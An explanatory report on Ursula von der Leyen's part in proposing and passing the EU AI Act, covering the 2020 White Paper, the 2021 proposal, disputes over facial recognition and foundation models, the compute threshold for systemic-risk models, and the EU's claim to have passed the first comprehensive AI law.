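# Ursula von der Leyen's role in proposing and passing the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

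## From a campaign promise to the April 2021 proposal

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, and leaves most others alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission throughout, and she had promised a law on AI before she took office. It is harder to say how much of the result is her work, because a Commission president shares lawmaking with many other people.

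Von der Leyen is a German politician who trained as a physician and whose posts in Angela Merkel's governments included labour minister and later defence minister. The European Parliament elected her president of the Commission on 16 July 2019. She received nine votes more than she needed, according to the Martens Centre's *Recommendations for the new European Commission President*.

### Who makes an EU law

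Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission writes a proposal and sends it to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Both can amend it. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, each examines the text in up to three rounds, called readings, and the law passes only if both agree on the same wording. Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission decides whether to write one and has to explain its decision.

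Negotiators for Parliament and the Council meet behind closed doors with the Commission to find a common wording. These meetings are called trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 of them in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, although the EU treaties never mention them. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Parliament and the Council must then each hold a formal vote on the agreed text.

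The Commission is a college of 27 commissioners, one from each member state. Under the treaty's *Provisions on the Institutions*, the president sets the guidelines within which the college works and decides how to organise it. EUR-Lex's *The College of Commissioners* explains that she also assigns the policy portfolios and can take them away. Since the Lisbon Treaty, she can force almost any commissioner to resign without the others' approval. In Verfassungsblog's *La Commission, c'est moi?* (2024), John Cotter argues that these powers let an assertive president treat commissioners almost as subordinates, and that von der Leyen understands this. He also argues that the president's power is limited because the college decides by majority, Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, and any president has to get along with national governments.

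For a law like the AI Act, a Commission president can ensure there is a proposal, choose the commissioners in charge of it and push for a date. The college of commissioners must then adopt the proposal. After that, she has no vote on the changes Parliament and the Council make to it.

### The 100-day pledge

Before Parliament votes on a candidate for Commission president, the candidate presents a programme called the political guidelines. In hers, von der Leyen promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days in office for "a coordinated European approach on the human and ethical implications" of AI. The pledge took up one sentence, and the next sentence was about using big data to create wealth.

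The deadline was bold, and by the autumn of 2019 there were already doubts about what would come of it. *'von der Leyen' Commission's major projects*, from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, reported that the parliamentary hearings of the new commissioners had revealed little about the substance, which fitted rumours that the initiative would be "relatively hollow". The agency had also seen a planning document from DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, describing an action plan that gave priority to research spending and infrastructure. Liability, algorithmic transparency and facial recognition had come up only vaguely.

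The new Commission took office on 1 December 2019, according to EU Reporter's *A Union that strives for more*, so the 100 days ran out on 10 March 2020. On 19 February, day 80, the Commission published a White Paper on AI. A White Paper sets out options for future policy and invites comment; it has no legal force and is not a draft law. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published an article on it by Kayser-Bril, headlined *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule, forgets regulation*.

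The criticism is fair, because von der Leyen had promised legislation and delivered a consultation document. By then, however, a weaker version of the promise had also been reported. Silicon Republic wrote that she had ordered her top deputies to come up with a coordinated European "approach" within 100 days, and the White Paper easily meets that description. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), the official justification that accompanies the proposal, mentions the commitment to legislate but omits the deadline.

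The White Paper outlined much of the later law. According to Kayser-Bril, the Commission planned to sort systems into risk categories and to call an application "high-risk" when both the sector and the use carried significant risks. Developers of high-risk systems would have to train them on sufficiently diverse data and let the authorities see that data, and testing centres would check whether the systems complied with the law. A draft had discussed a ban on live facial recognition, but the published version contained no ban and would allow the technology where there was a "substantial public interest".

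Von der Leyen presented the White Paper in person and wrote an op-ed for newspapers across the EU, from *Handelsblatt* to the *Irish Examiner*. Von der Leyen (2020) began the op-ed, *European Commission President talks about shaping Europe's digital future*, with "I am a tech optimist" and traced her optimism to her time as a medical student. Much of the article is about data, investment and Europe's need for its own digital capacities. On AI, she promised to concentrate on high-risk applications, meaning those that concern people's health, their jobs or the work of the police. She added, "The aim is not more regulation, but practical safeguards."

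This is an odd sentence from someone who had pledged a law seven months earlier, though perhaps she meant only to reassure business. She then draws a comparison with cars and food, which are among the most heavily regulated industries. She was more exact on the day of the launch, when she said in the *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy* (2020) that high-risk AI would have to pass tests and be certified before it reached the European market, just as cars, cosmetics and toys are. She also said that a person must always stay in control of critical decisions and that training data must be free of bias. Her example was a diagnostic tool that has learned mainly from data about men and so will not work properly for women.

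Von der Leyen publicly described testing before sale, the central mechanism of the AI Act, fourteen months before the Commission proposed the Act. That does not mean the idea was hers. She was presenting a document that the whole college of commissioners had adopted that day, and Kayser-Bril notes that the idea of risk categories was in line with earlier proposals from Germany's data ethics commission.

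Her next public commitment came in September 2020, in the Commission president's annual speech to Parliament. In the *State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2020), she named AI as the second of three digital priorities, between industrial data and infrastructure. She said AI would open up new worlds, but that these needed rules. "Algorithms must not be a black box," she said, and there had to be clear rules for when something goes wrong. The Commission would propose a law the next year. The passage on AI is six sentences long, in a speech that dealt mostly with the pandemic, the economic recovery and the climate. But it gave Parliament a new date to replace the one she had missed, and she met it.

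### The proposal and its authors

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021, day 507 of von der Leyen's term. Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president in charge of digital policy, explained it to the press. In *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*, she said the rules address what people use AI for rather than the technology itself, and she asked her listeners to picture a pyramid.

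The bottom tier covers the great majority of applications, such as spam filters, which carry little or no risk and faced no new duties under the proposal. The second tier covers limited-risk uses, such as a chatbot that helps a customer book a ticket. Its provider would have to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. The third tier, high risk, was the main focus of the proposal. Vestager's examples included software that sifts job applications. Its provider would have to use high-quality data, document how the system works, inform the users, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The top tier covers uses that the Commission wanted to ban outright, such as social scoring, where a citizen who breaks traffic rules or pays the rent late gets a poor score, and the authorities or a bank then treat that person worse.

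National authorities would enforce these rules. A company that persisted with a banned practice risked a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. The proposal had no separate rules for foundation models, the broadly trained models that governments would argue over in 2023.

The Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum that its proposal "delivers on the political commitment by President von der Leyen". It also described the proposal as a response to explicit requests from Parliament and from the European Council, where the member states' heads of state or government meet. The European Council had called in 2017 for "a sense of urgency" about emerging trends, including AI, and in October 2020 it wanted the Commission to determine clearly which applications count as high-risk. Parliament went further that month, adopting a resolution that recommended legislation on the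 ethics of AI and included the full text of a regulation.

Parliament's resolution came fifteen months after von der Leyen's pledge and a month after she had announced the law for 2021, so it cannot have prompted either. Parliament cannot formally propose most laws itself, but von der Leyen had promised in her 2019 guidelines to answer its requests for legislation with a legislative act, so the resolution may have made it harder for the Commission to back out. The European Council's 2017 call came before her pledge, but in the words the Commission quoted, the Council asked for urgency and high ethical standards and did not mention an AI law.

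The case against giving von der Leyen most of the credit is that a good deal of the preparatory work happened before she took office. At the launch, Vestager spoke of "three years of work", counting from 2018, when the previous Commission published an AI strategy. A group of experts wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI, a forum of 4,000 stakeholders debated what AI would mean for society, and the White Paper drew more than 1,200 responses. Vestager did not mention von der Leyen in the speech. The Commission's notice of the same day, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), includes statements from Vestager and from Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, but none from the president.

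The fact that Vestager and Breton presented the proposal reveals little about von der Leyen's role, because commissioners normally present the laws in their own field and she had assigned them theirs. The 2019 planning document is better evidence. It suggests that when she made her promise, the responsible department was thinking mainly of an action plan and had no settled plan for a law. Her pledge committed the Commission to legislation when its officials might have stopped short of it. Given what Parliament and the European Council were asking for by late 2020, the Commission would probably have made some proposal anyway, perhaps later. Nothing in the public record ties the tiers, the lists of uses or the duties to her personally.

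### The dispute over facial recognition

Von der Leyen did take a position, in a document she signed, on one part of the proposal's content: remote biometric identification. This means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, usually by checking them against a database. Police who connect such a system to street cameras can, in principle, look for a suspect among everyone who walks past.

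Campaigners were asking for a ban before the proposal. On 8 March 2021, 116 members of Parliament from across the parties backed them in an open letter to von der Leyen, according to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*. The members wanted the proposal to respect fundamental rights, if necessary by prohibiting applications incompatible with them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had called for "red lines", and its *MEPs agree we need AI red lines to put people over profit* (2021) presents the letter as support for that call. More than 50 civil society organisations sent their own letter on 1 April.

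On 13 April, a draft of the law leaked. Members of Parliament sent two letters about it, on 15 and 16 April; the campaign page Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge EU ban biometric mass surveillance* links to both. The earlier letter went to von der Leyen and five of her commissioners. It had about 40 signatories, the first of whom was Patrick Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party. They welcomed the draft's list of prohibited practices but objected that public authorities could escape the prohibitions by invoking public security, which is how governments usually justify mass surveillance. They also feared that the articles on biometric identification, instead of banning it in public places, might create a legal basis for surveillance that was unlawful at the time.

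In a reply signed on 10 May, von der Leyen (2021) said that the leaked document did not reflect the Commission's final position. She agreed that mass surveillance could have a chilling effect on democracy and might keep people from exercising their freedom of assembly, but she defended the proposal as it stood. The police should "in principle" not use real-time identification in public places, with "a few, narrowly defined exceptions". They could use it for targeted searches for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children, to respond to a threat of a terrorist attack, and to search for perpetrators of serious crimes on the European Arrest Warrant list. Any use would need limits in time and space, a basis in national law and a specific authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

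Breyer was not persuaded. In his press release *AI proposal*, he answered her examples one by one. She had mentioned that the technology can help visually impaired people, and he replied that nobody had asked to ban that. He is right, and the example does not support the case for police cameras. He also disputed that a search with false positive rates of up to 99 per cent could count as "targeted". A system can produce that figure even if it judges nearly every face correctly. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, ten of which belong to wanted people, and wrongly flags one innocent face in a hundred. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are false. Whether that rules out the technology depends on what the police do after an alarm, which neither of them addressed.

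Breyer's last objection is his strongest. He argued that thousands of people are wanted for serious crimes at any given time, so an exception for finding them could justify running the cameras everywhere and permanently. Von der Leyen's answer, in effect, was to require an authorisation limited in time and place, which Breyer's statement does not address. The exception is narrow if courts grant authorisations rarely and for a few streets, but Breyer is right if they routinely renew them.

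The final law was closer to her letter than to his demand. Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces except for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to locate suspects of serious crimes. Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a ban without these exceptions but gave it up in the trilogues.

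The critics did win some changes. The list of crimes is shorter than in the proposal, and a crime must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. For emotion recognition and software that sorts people by biometric traits, von der Leyen had offered transparency duties, plus the high-risk rules in sensitive areas. Breyer had called transparency clearly inadequate. Article 5 now bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data.

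The three surviving exceptions are not proof of her influence. Her letter came nineteen days after the proposal and follows it closely, and Vestager had already explained the same rule at the launch, including the case of a missing child. National governments, which run the police, had their own reasons to keep the exceptions. The ban in principle may be more interesting, because the April letter's signatories had found no such ban in the leaked draft. Somebody in the Commission added it, but it is unclear whether that was von der Leyen or whether the letters had anything to do with it.

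### The addresses of 2021 and 2022

After April 2021 the text was with Parliament and the Council, and von der Leyen said very little about it in her most prominent speeches. In *State of the Union 2021*, her first such address after the proposal, she listed four aims of the Commission's recent digital proposals (von der Leyen, 2021). The last, "to channel the power of artificial intelligence", was the speech's only mention of AI. She did not name the AI Act or urge Parliament and the Council to move faster on it, though she did urge them to speed up work on the stalled migration pact. Among digital topics, she dwelt on semiconductors, for which she announced a new law, the European Chips Act.

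A year later, von der Leyen (2022) did not mention artificial intelligence at all in *State of the Union Address 2022*. Russia had invaded Ukraine and gas prices had risen more than tenfold, and she spent most of the speech on the war, energy and the economy. She also mentioned the Chips Act, raw materials and a European Year of Skills.

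## The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after von der Leyen's State of the Union address. ChatGPT ran on a kind of model that the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for. A year later, a dispute over whether and how to regulate such models nearly stopped the AI Act from passing.

### A law about uses and a model with many uses

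The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, which suits a program with one job, such as sifting job applications. It does not suit a foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023, can write a birthday poem and can also rank job candidates for a recruiter. The same model therefore has uses at the bottom of Vestager's pyramid and near the top.

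Lawmakers could put all the duties on the company that builds a high-risk product on a foundation model. But a small firm that builds a hiring tool on GPT-4 cannot vouch for the training data, because OpenAI chose it and the firm has never seen it. Lawmakers could instead treat the model itself as high-risk because somebody might put it to a high-risk use. Its developer would then have to meet strict duties because of uses it may never hear about, even if nearly everyone uses the model for something harmless.

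The Council tried both approaches before ChatGPT existed. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, drafted an article under which general-purpose AI would be subject to duties only when someone put it to a regulated use. The French presidency of 2022 wanted some duties for any general-purpose AI that might serve as a high-risk system, and the Czech presidency after it wanted all the high-risk duties to apply. ChatGPT made the issue more urgent, but IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a 2026 retrospective from an association of privacy professionals, goes a little too far in crediting it with bringing general-purpose AI into the law. The Council was a week from finishing its draft when the chatbot appeared, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical account of how the law came about.

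The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023. Spain, which held the Council presidency when the two had to be reconciled, compared them in a note to the national ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for foundation models, which would apply before anyone built the models into a product and regardless of their risk category.

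### Von der Leyen's two speeches

At the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September 2023, von der Leyen said it was telling that even the makers of AI were calling on politicians to regulate it (*Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, 2023). In the same speech, she said the EU had presented the first AI law in 2020, but the White Paper came out that year and the law was not proposed until 2021. Bloomberg's *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023) reported that she suggested an oversight body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

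Three days later she put these ideas to the European Parliament at greater length in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023). She quoted a one-sentence warning from hundreds of AI developers and academics that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated and that the window for guiding it responsibly was narrowing. She proposed a global framework with three pillars: "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation".

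The guardrails were the AI Act, which von der Leyen called a blueprint for the whole world and asked Parliament and the Council to adopt as soon as possible. On governance, she repeated the idea of a global panel of scientists, tech companies and independent experts to advise on AI's risks and benefits. Guiding innovation included opening Europe's public supercomputers to AI start-ups. Breton said this would cut the time they need to train a model from months or years to days or weeks, as Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*.

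Her remedy did not match her warning well. She asked Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act quickly, but her Commission's proposal dealt with hiring software, social scoring and police cameras. If the danger is that a very capable model could contribute to a catastrophe, the relevant provisions were those on foundation models, which Parliament had added and the negotiators had not settled. She did not mention those provisions in the speech or indicate whether she preferred Parliament's version or the Council's.

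Silicon Continent cites the speech as an example of the apocalyptic mood in which lawmakers "bolted" rules for general-purpose models onto a nearly finished law. That mood existed, but the speech cannot have started the push for those rules, because Parliament had voted for its version three months earlier.

She was much more specific on 2 November at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In the *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she drew lessons from three older technologies. Nuclear physics showed why scientists must be independent and free to call out risks. Aviation had become safe because the industry publishes and investigates every error, and cybersecurity depends on organisations warning each other quickly. She said developers must act fast when problems occur, before and after a model goes on the market, because nobody can test a complex algorithm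 exhaustively.

From this she derived four pillars. The first was a community of independent scientists with public funding and access to supercomputers, and the second was a set of internationally accepted procedures for testing AI safety. Under the third, developers would report every significant incident caused by error or misuse, and somebody would follow it up. The fourth was an international system of alerts fed by "trusted flaggers". She no longer proposed the climate-style panel, which she recalled as an earlier idea, and said the debate since then had made clearer what was needed.

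Von der Leyen also set out a general principle that companies have more responsibility when their models are more capable and carry greater risks. She said that public authorities needed binding rules and powers of intervention "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". She then described a European AI Office that could oversee the most advanced models, help develop testing standards, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all 27 member states.

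This was a position on the disputed question, although she never used the term "foundation model". If responsibility grows with a model's capability, then the law has to cover the model itself and not only its uses. This departed from the approach Vestager had explained in 2021, but the negotiators were already moving in that direction. At a trilogue on 24 October, they had come close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, and Parliament had given up its demand for the same rules for all. Von der Leyen also described the AI Office as already under discussion in the legislative process. Parliament's June text had provided for one as an independent EU body.

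### The deadlock

For a week after Bletchley, the talks moved in the direction she had described. Spain circulated a draft of the tiered rules on 5 November. Two days later, Spain proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

The talks broke down on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy had turned against any binding rules for foundation models, which left Spain without a clear mandate to negotiate for the Council. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives walked out of the meeting together. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, left with them. He said a few days later, in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, that at the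 time of the walkout he would have given the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%".

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Developers would publish model cards, which are data sheets describing a model's capabilities and limits. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. Sanctions would come only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong (Euractiv, 2023).

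They argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, especially since the Commission itself made it in 2021. A language model harms nobody until someone uses it, and the same model may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, also gave an industrial reason, saying that Europe should regulate applications if it wants to play in the top AI league.

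A security flaw or bias in a foundation model may carry over to every product built on it, and the companies that make those products often cannot see it, let alone fix it. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis objected that the three-country plan would shift the costs of compliance from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies downstream. He also asked how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. This overstates the problem a little, since the three-country paper did propose a body to check the model cards and allowed for later sanctions. Still, a company could have ignored the code for some time without paying a fine.

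Parliament reacted badly to the paper, which one of its officials described to Euractiv as "a declaration of war". Voss wrote that Parliament could not accept it and that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for (Meyer, 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). Three days before the paper, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had raised a possible compromise in which the Act could leave out foundation models and a future AI body could deal with them through secondary rules, though he told Agence Europe that he did not like the idea (*Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

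By 27 November Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept codes of conduct, but only alongside binding duties. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, they wanted all developers to pass technical information to the companies that build on their models. They also wanted binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. The future AI Office would be able to examine the documentation and evaluate the models. Spain replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, and the meeting ended without progress.

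### The lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two young companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had a direct interest in the governments' position. Both were building foundation models and feared that regulation would keep them from catching up with their American rivals. Mistral's chief lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022. As minister, he had said that Europe needed more regulation of AI, even if its rules differed from those of the United States.

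Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, collected evidence of Aleph Alpha's and Mistral's access to officials. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. The company insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications, not models, which became the German government's position. Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after it was founded.

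The group concludes that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". Their access is well documented and the governments' arguments match theirs. But this argument had been the basis of the law since 2021, so the governments did not need a start-up to supply it, and Berlin and Paris had their own reasons for wanting national AI champions. The timing is stronger evidence of the start-ups' influence, because neither government had stopped the Council from adopting duties for general-purpose AI in December 2022, before Mistral existed and before there was much money in European foundation models.

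### The Commission's compromise text

The Commission took the first step out of the deadlock on 19 November, a day after the three-country paper, when it presented a compromise text. According to Taylor Wessing, the text kept the tiers but softened the duties. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI models", such as GPT-4, and "general-purpose AI systems", such as ChatGPT, which put a model into a form that people can use. Developers of all such models would have to provide model cards, an idea that also appeared in the three-country paper. Models with systemic risk would face additional monitoring, and the Commission would draw up codes of practice to explain how companies could comply. The text did not mention sanctions.

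Meyer called this "weak sauce" next to what Parliament wanted, but it let the governments point to codes and model cards and gave Parliament duties in the law itself. In a note of 28 November, a day after refusing to go beyond codes, Spain asked the other governments to accept a text on these lines. The Commission seems to have stayed closely involved in the drafting. A version from 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), marks its changes against the second version of a "Commission compromise proposal".

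The contemporary reports on the deadlock quote ministers, members of Parliament and advisers, but contain no statement about it by von der Leyen, although she presides over the institution that wrote the text and had spoken on the subject seventeen days earlier. They also mention no action by her private office. As late as 7 December, *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) quoted her speech at Bletchley for her views on the AI Office. She welcomed the agreement on 9 December, when it was complete. She may have called Berlin or Paris in the meantime, or left the matter to Breton and the officials, but there is no evidence for either. This report therefore attributes the compromise to the Commission rather than to her personally.

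### Two tiers and a threshold

Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models early in the final trilogue, on 7 December. Developers of such models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from most of these duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

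Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Spain's November draft had required an evaluation of every general-purpose model, but the deal dropped that requirement for models without systemic risk.

The difficulty is to decide which models belong in this group. Nobody has a reliable measure of systemic risk, so the negotiators used the amount of computation that goes into training. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

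training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training uses about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

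Spain's draft of 28 November had put the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, so the presumption would not have covered either of these models. The draft also had a separate test for reach, which a model met once it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. According to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), the deal set the threshold ten times lower and made the number of business users one of several criteria by which the AI Office can designate further models.

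The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) still thought the threshold too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it at the time. Computation is also a crude measure, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. But a developer can calculate it before training, whereas the model's capabilities are known only afterwards.

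The companies that had lobbied hardest were content with the final Act. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, called it "perfectly manageable", and the head of Aleph Alpha praised the improvements "on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory takes their reaction as proof that industry won. Industry did win a good deal, because most models now face little more than transparency duties. But the three governments failed to keep all foundation models free of binding rules, as they had wanted.

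### The result and the Bletchley speech

The outcome resembles what von der Leyen described five weeks earlier. The right-hand column below draws on the European Commission's announcement of the deal, *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| What she called for at Bletchley | What the deal contained |
|---|---|
| Independent scientists with public money and supercomputers | A panel of independent experts that helps to classify and test models |
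| International standards for testing | Compulsory evaluation and adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, with details in EU codes of practice |
| Reports on every significant incident | Monitoring and reporting of serious incidents, for models with systemic risk |
| International alerts from trusted flaggers | Alerts on systemic risks from the expert panel |
| Responsibility that grows with capability | Two tiers, with training computation as the first test |
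| Binding rules behind self-regulation | Binding duties, which companies can meet by following a code |
| An AI Office for the most advanced models | An AI Office that supervises all general-purpose models |

Von der Leyen had asked for standards and alerts that work across borders, but an EU law could provide them only within the EU. This was the main gap between her requests and the deal on models, which also left out public money and computing time for scientists.

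The resemblance is weak evidence of her influence, because much of the plan had already been proposed before she spoke. She publicly supported it when it seemed likely to pass, and the Commission's compromise later preserved its main features despite opposition from three large governments. Parliament had wanted the AI Office to be an independent body, but in November Spain proposed placing it within the Commission, arguing that this would be the most effective use of resources, and the final deal did so. This gave the Commission, which von der Leyen leads, the power to supervise the most advanced models.

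## The December 2023 agreement, the 2024 adoption and the claim to be first

The negotiators still disagreed about police use of AI after they had settled the rules for general-purpose models. Their final trilogue had begun on Wednesday 6 December 2023, according to China Daily. They worked through the night, broke off on Thursday after 22 hours, met again on Friday and finished late that evening. Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, put the total at 37 hours and called it an "ultramarathon session".

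Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the talks for the Council. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for Parliament, and Breton represented the Commission. Commission presidents do not normally sit in trilogues, and nothing in Breton's statement or von der Leyen's suggests she took part in this one.

Breton wrote that the negotiators spent a lot of time on how far the police may use AI. They agreed on the list of bans, with the exceptions for live facial recognition, and on high-risk uses in policing, the workplace and education. They agreed to let companies test high-risk systems outside the laboratory, with safeguards. The maximum fine for a banned practice rose from 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in the proposal to 7 per cent.

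### Von der Leyen's statement

The next day, in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement*, von der Leyen (2023) spoke of "a historic moment". She said the law was a commitment from her political guidelines, "and we delivered", but did not mention the 100-day deadline.

She also said that the agreement "focuses regulation on identifiable risks". That describes the 2021 proposal, with its lists of uses, better than it describes the agreement. The computation threshold for general-purpose models applies before anyone has identified a particular danger, and developers of models above it must then look for dangers.

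Part of the statement covered measures outside the Act. Von der Leyen again mentioned opening Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups, along with more than €1 billion a year in EU research funding and a voluntary pact for companies willing to comply early. These measures did not depend on the trilogue, but mentioning them let her present a law full of duties as part of a policy for growth.

The two statements differ on who deserves the credit, and neither von der Leyen nor Breton mentioned the other. Von der Leyen thanked Parliament and the Council. Breton wrote of a mission he had begun when he joined the Commission in 2019. He added that companies backed by non-EU countries had tried to discourage the Commission, because they knew that whoever makes the first rules has an advantage in setting the global standard.

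### Was it the first law on AI?

The Commission had claimed to be first since the day it proposed the Act, which it announced as the "first-ever legal framework on AI". At the G20 summit in September 2023, von der Leyen said the EU had presented "the first ever law" on AI. Three days later, before the European Parliament, she narrowed the claim to the first comprehensive law, and kept to that in her December statement. She also called the deal a "global first", according to *Dawn of the EU's AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

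Broad claims that the AI Act was the first AI law are wrong. Since January 2020, Illinois has required employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants about it, explain how it works and get their consent. That law covers only one use of AI, but it took effect before the Commission published its White Paper.

China is the more serious counterexample. It had three sets of binding rules in force by the time of the G20 speech:

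- Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover the software that chooses what people see in news feeds and online shops. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion must register them with the state.
- Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require labels on realistic generated or altered images, audio and video.
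- Rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and keep out content that the state forbids.

Von der Leyen's claim at the G20 can be narrowly defended because she said "presented", and the Commission made its proposal in April 2021, four months before China published a draft of its first set of AI rules. But China finished all three sets while the EU was still negotiating, so Chinese companies already had to follow AI rules when she spoke in New Delhi.

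The claim to be first is defensible because it is limited to "comprehensive" laws. Each Chinese set of rules covers one kind of technology, and the Illinois law covers one practice of employers. The AI Act has a single definition of an AI system and applies it across the economy, to both private companies and public authorities, with duties that range from none to an outright ban. Lawyers call such a law horizontal. However, it exempts military and national security uses and systems built only for scientific research. Peru had also passed a general law on AI in July 2023, but that was a short text about principles and promotion, without the AI Act's detailed duties and heavy fines.

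The December 2023 claim holds up if "comprehensive" means both broad and enforceable. The European Commission has not used that wording consistently. Its page on the AI Act, updated in 2026, has "first-ever legal framework on AI" in one sentence and "first-ever comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide" in the next.

### A blueprint for the whole world?

In September 2023, von der Leyen called the AI Act a blueprint for the whole world. It could hardly have been one then, because Parliament and the Council had not yet agreed on its text. In December she was more careful and promised "a substantial contribution" to global guardrails. Expectations remained high in 2024, when DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* reported that the rules would probably serve as a signpost for other governments.

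South Korea has come closest to following the EU's AI Act. Under its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since 22 January 2026, operators of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending must manage risks, be able to explain results and keep a person in charge. Providers of generative AI must label what it produces. But the Korean law bans no uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, with no fines during a grace period of at least a year. Under the EU law, a company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Vietnam's law, passed in December 2025 and in effect since March 2026, also sorts systems by risk.

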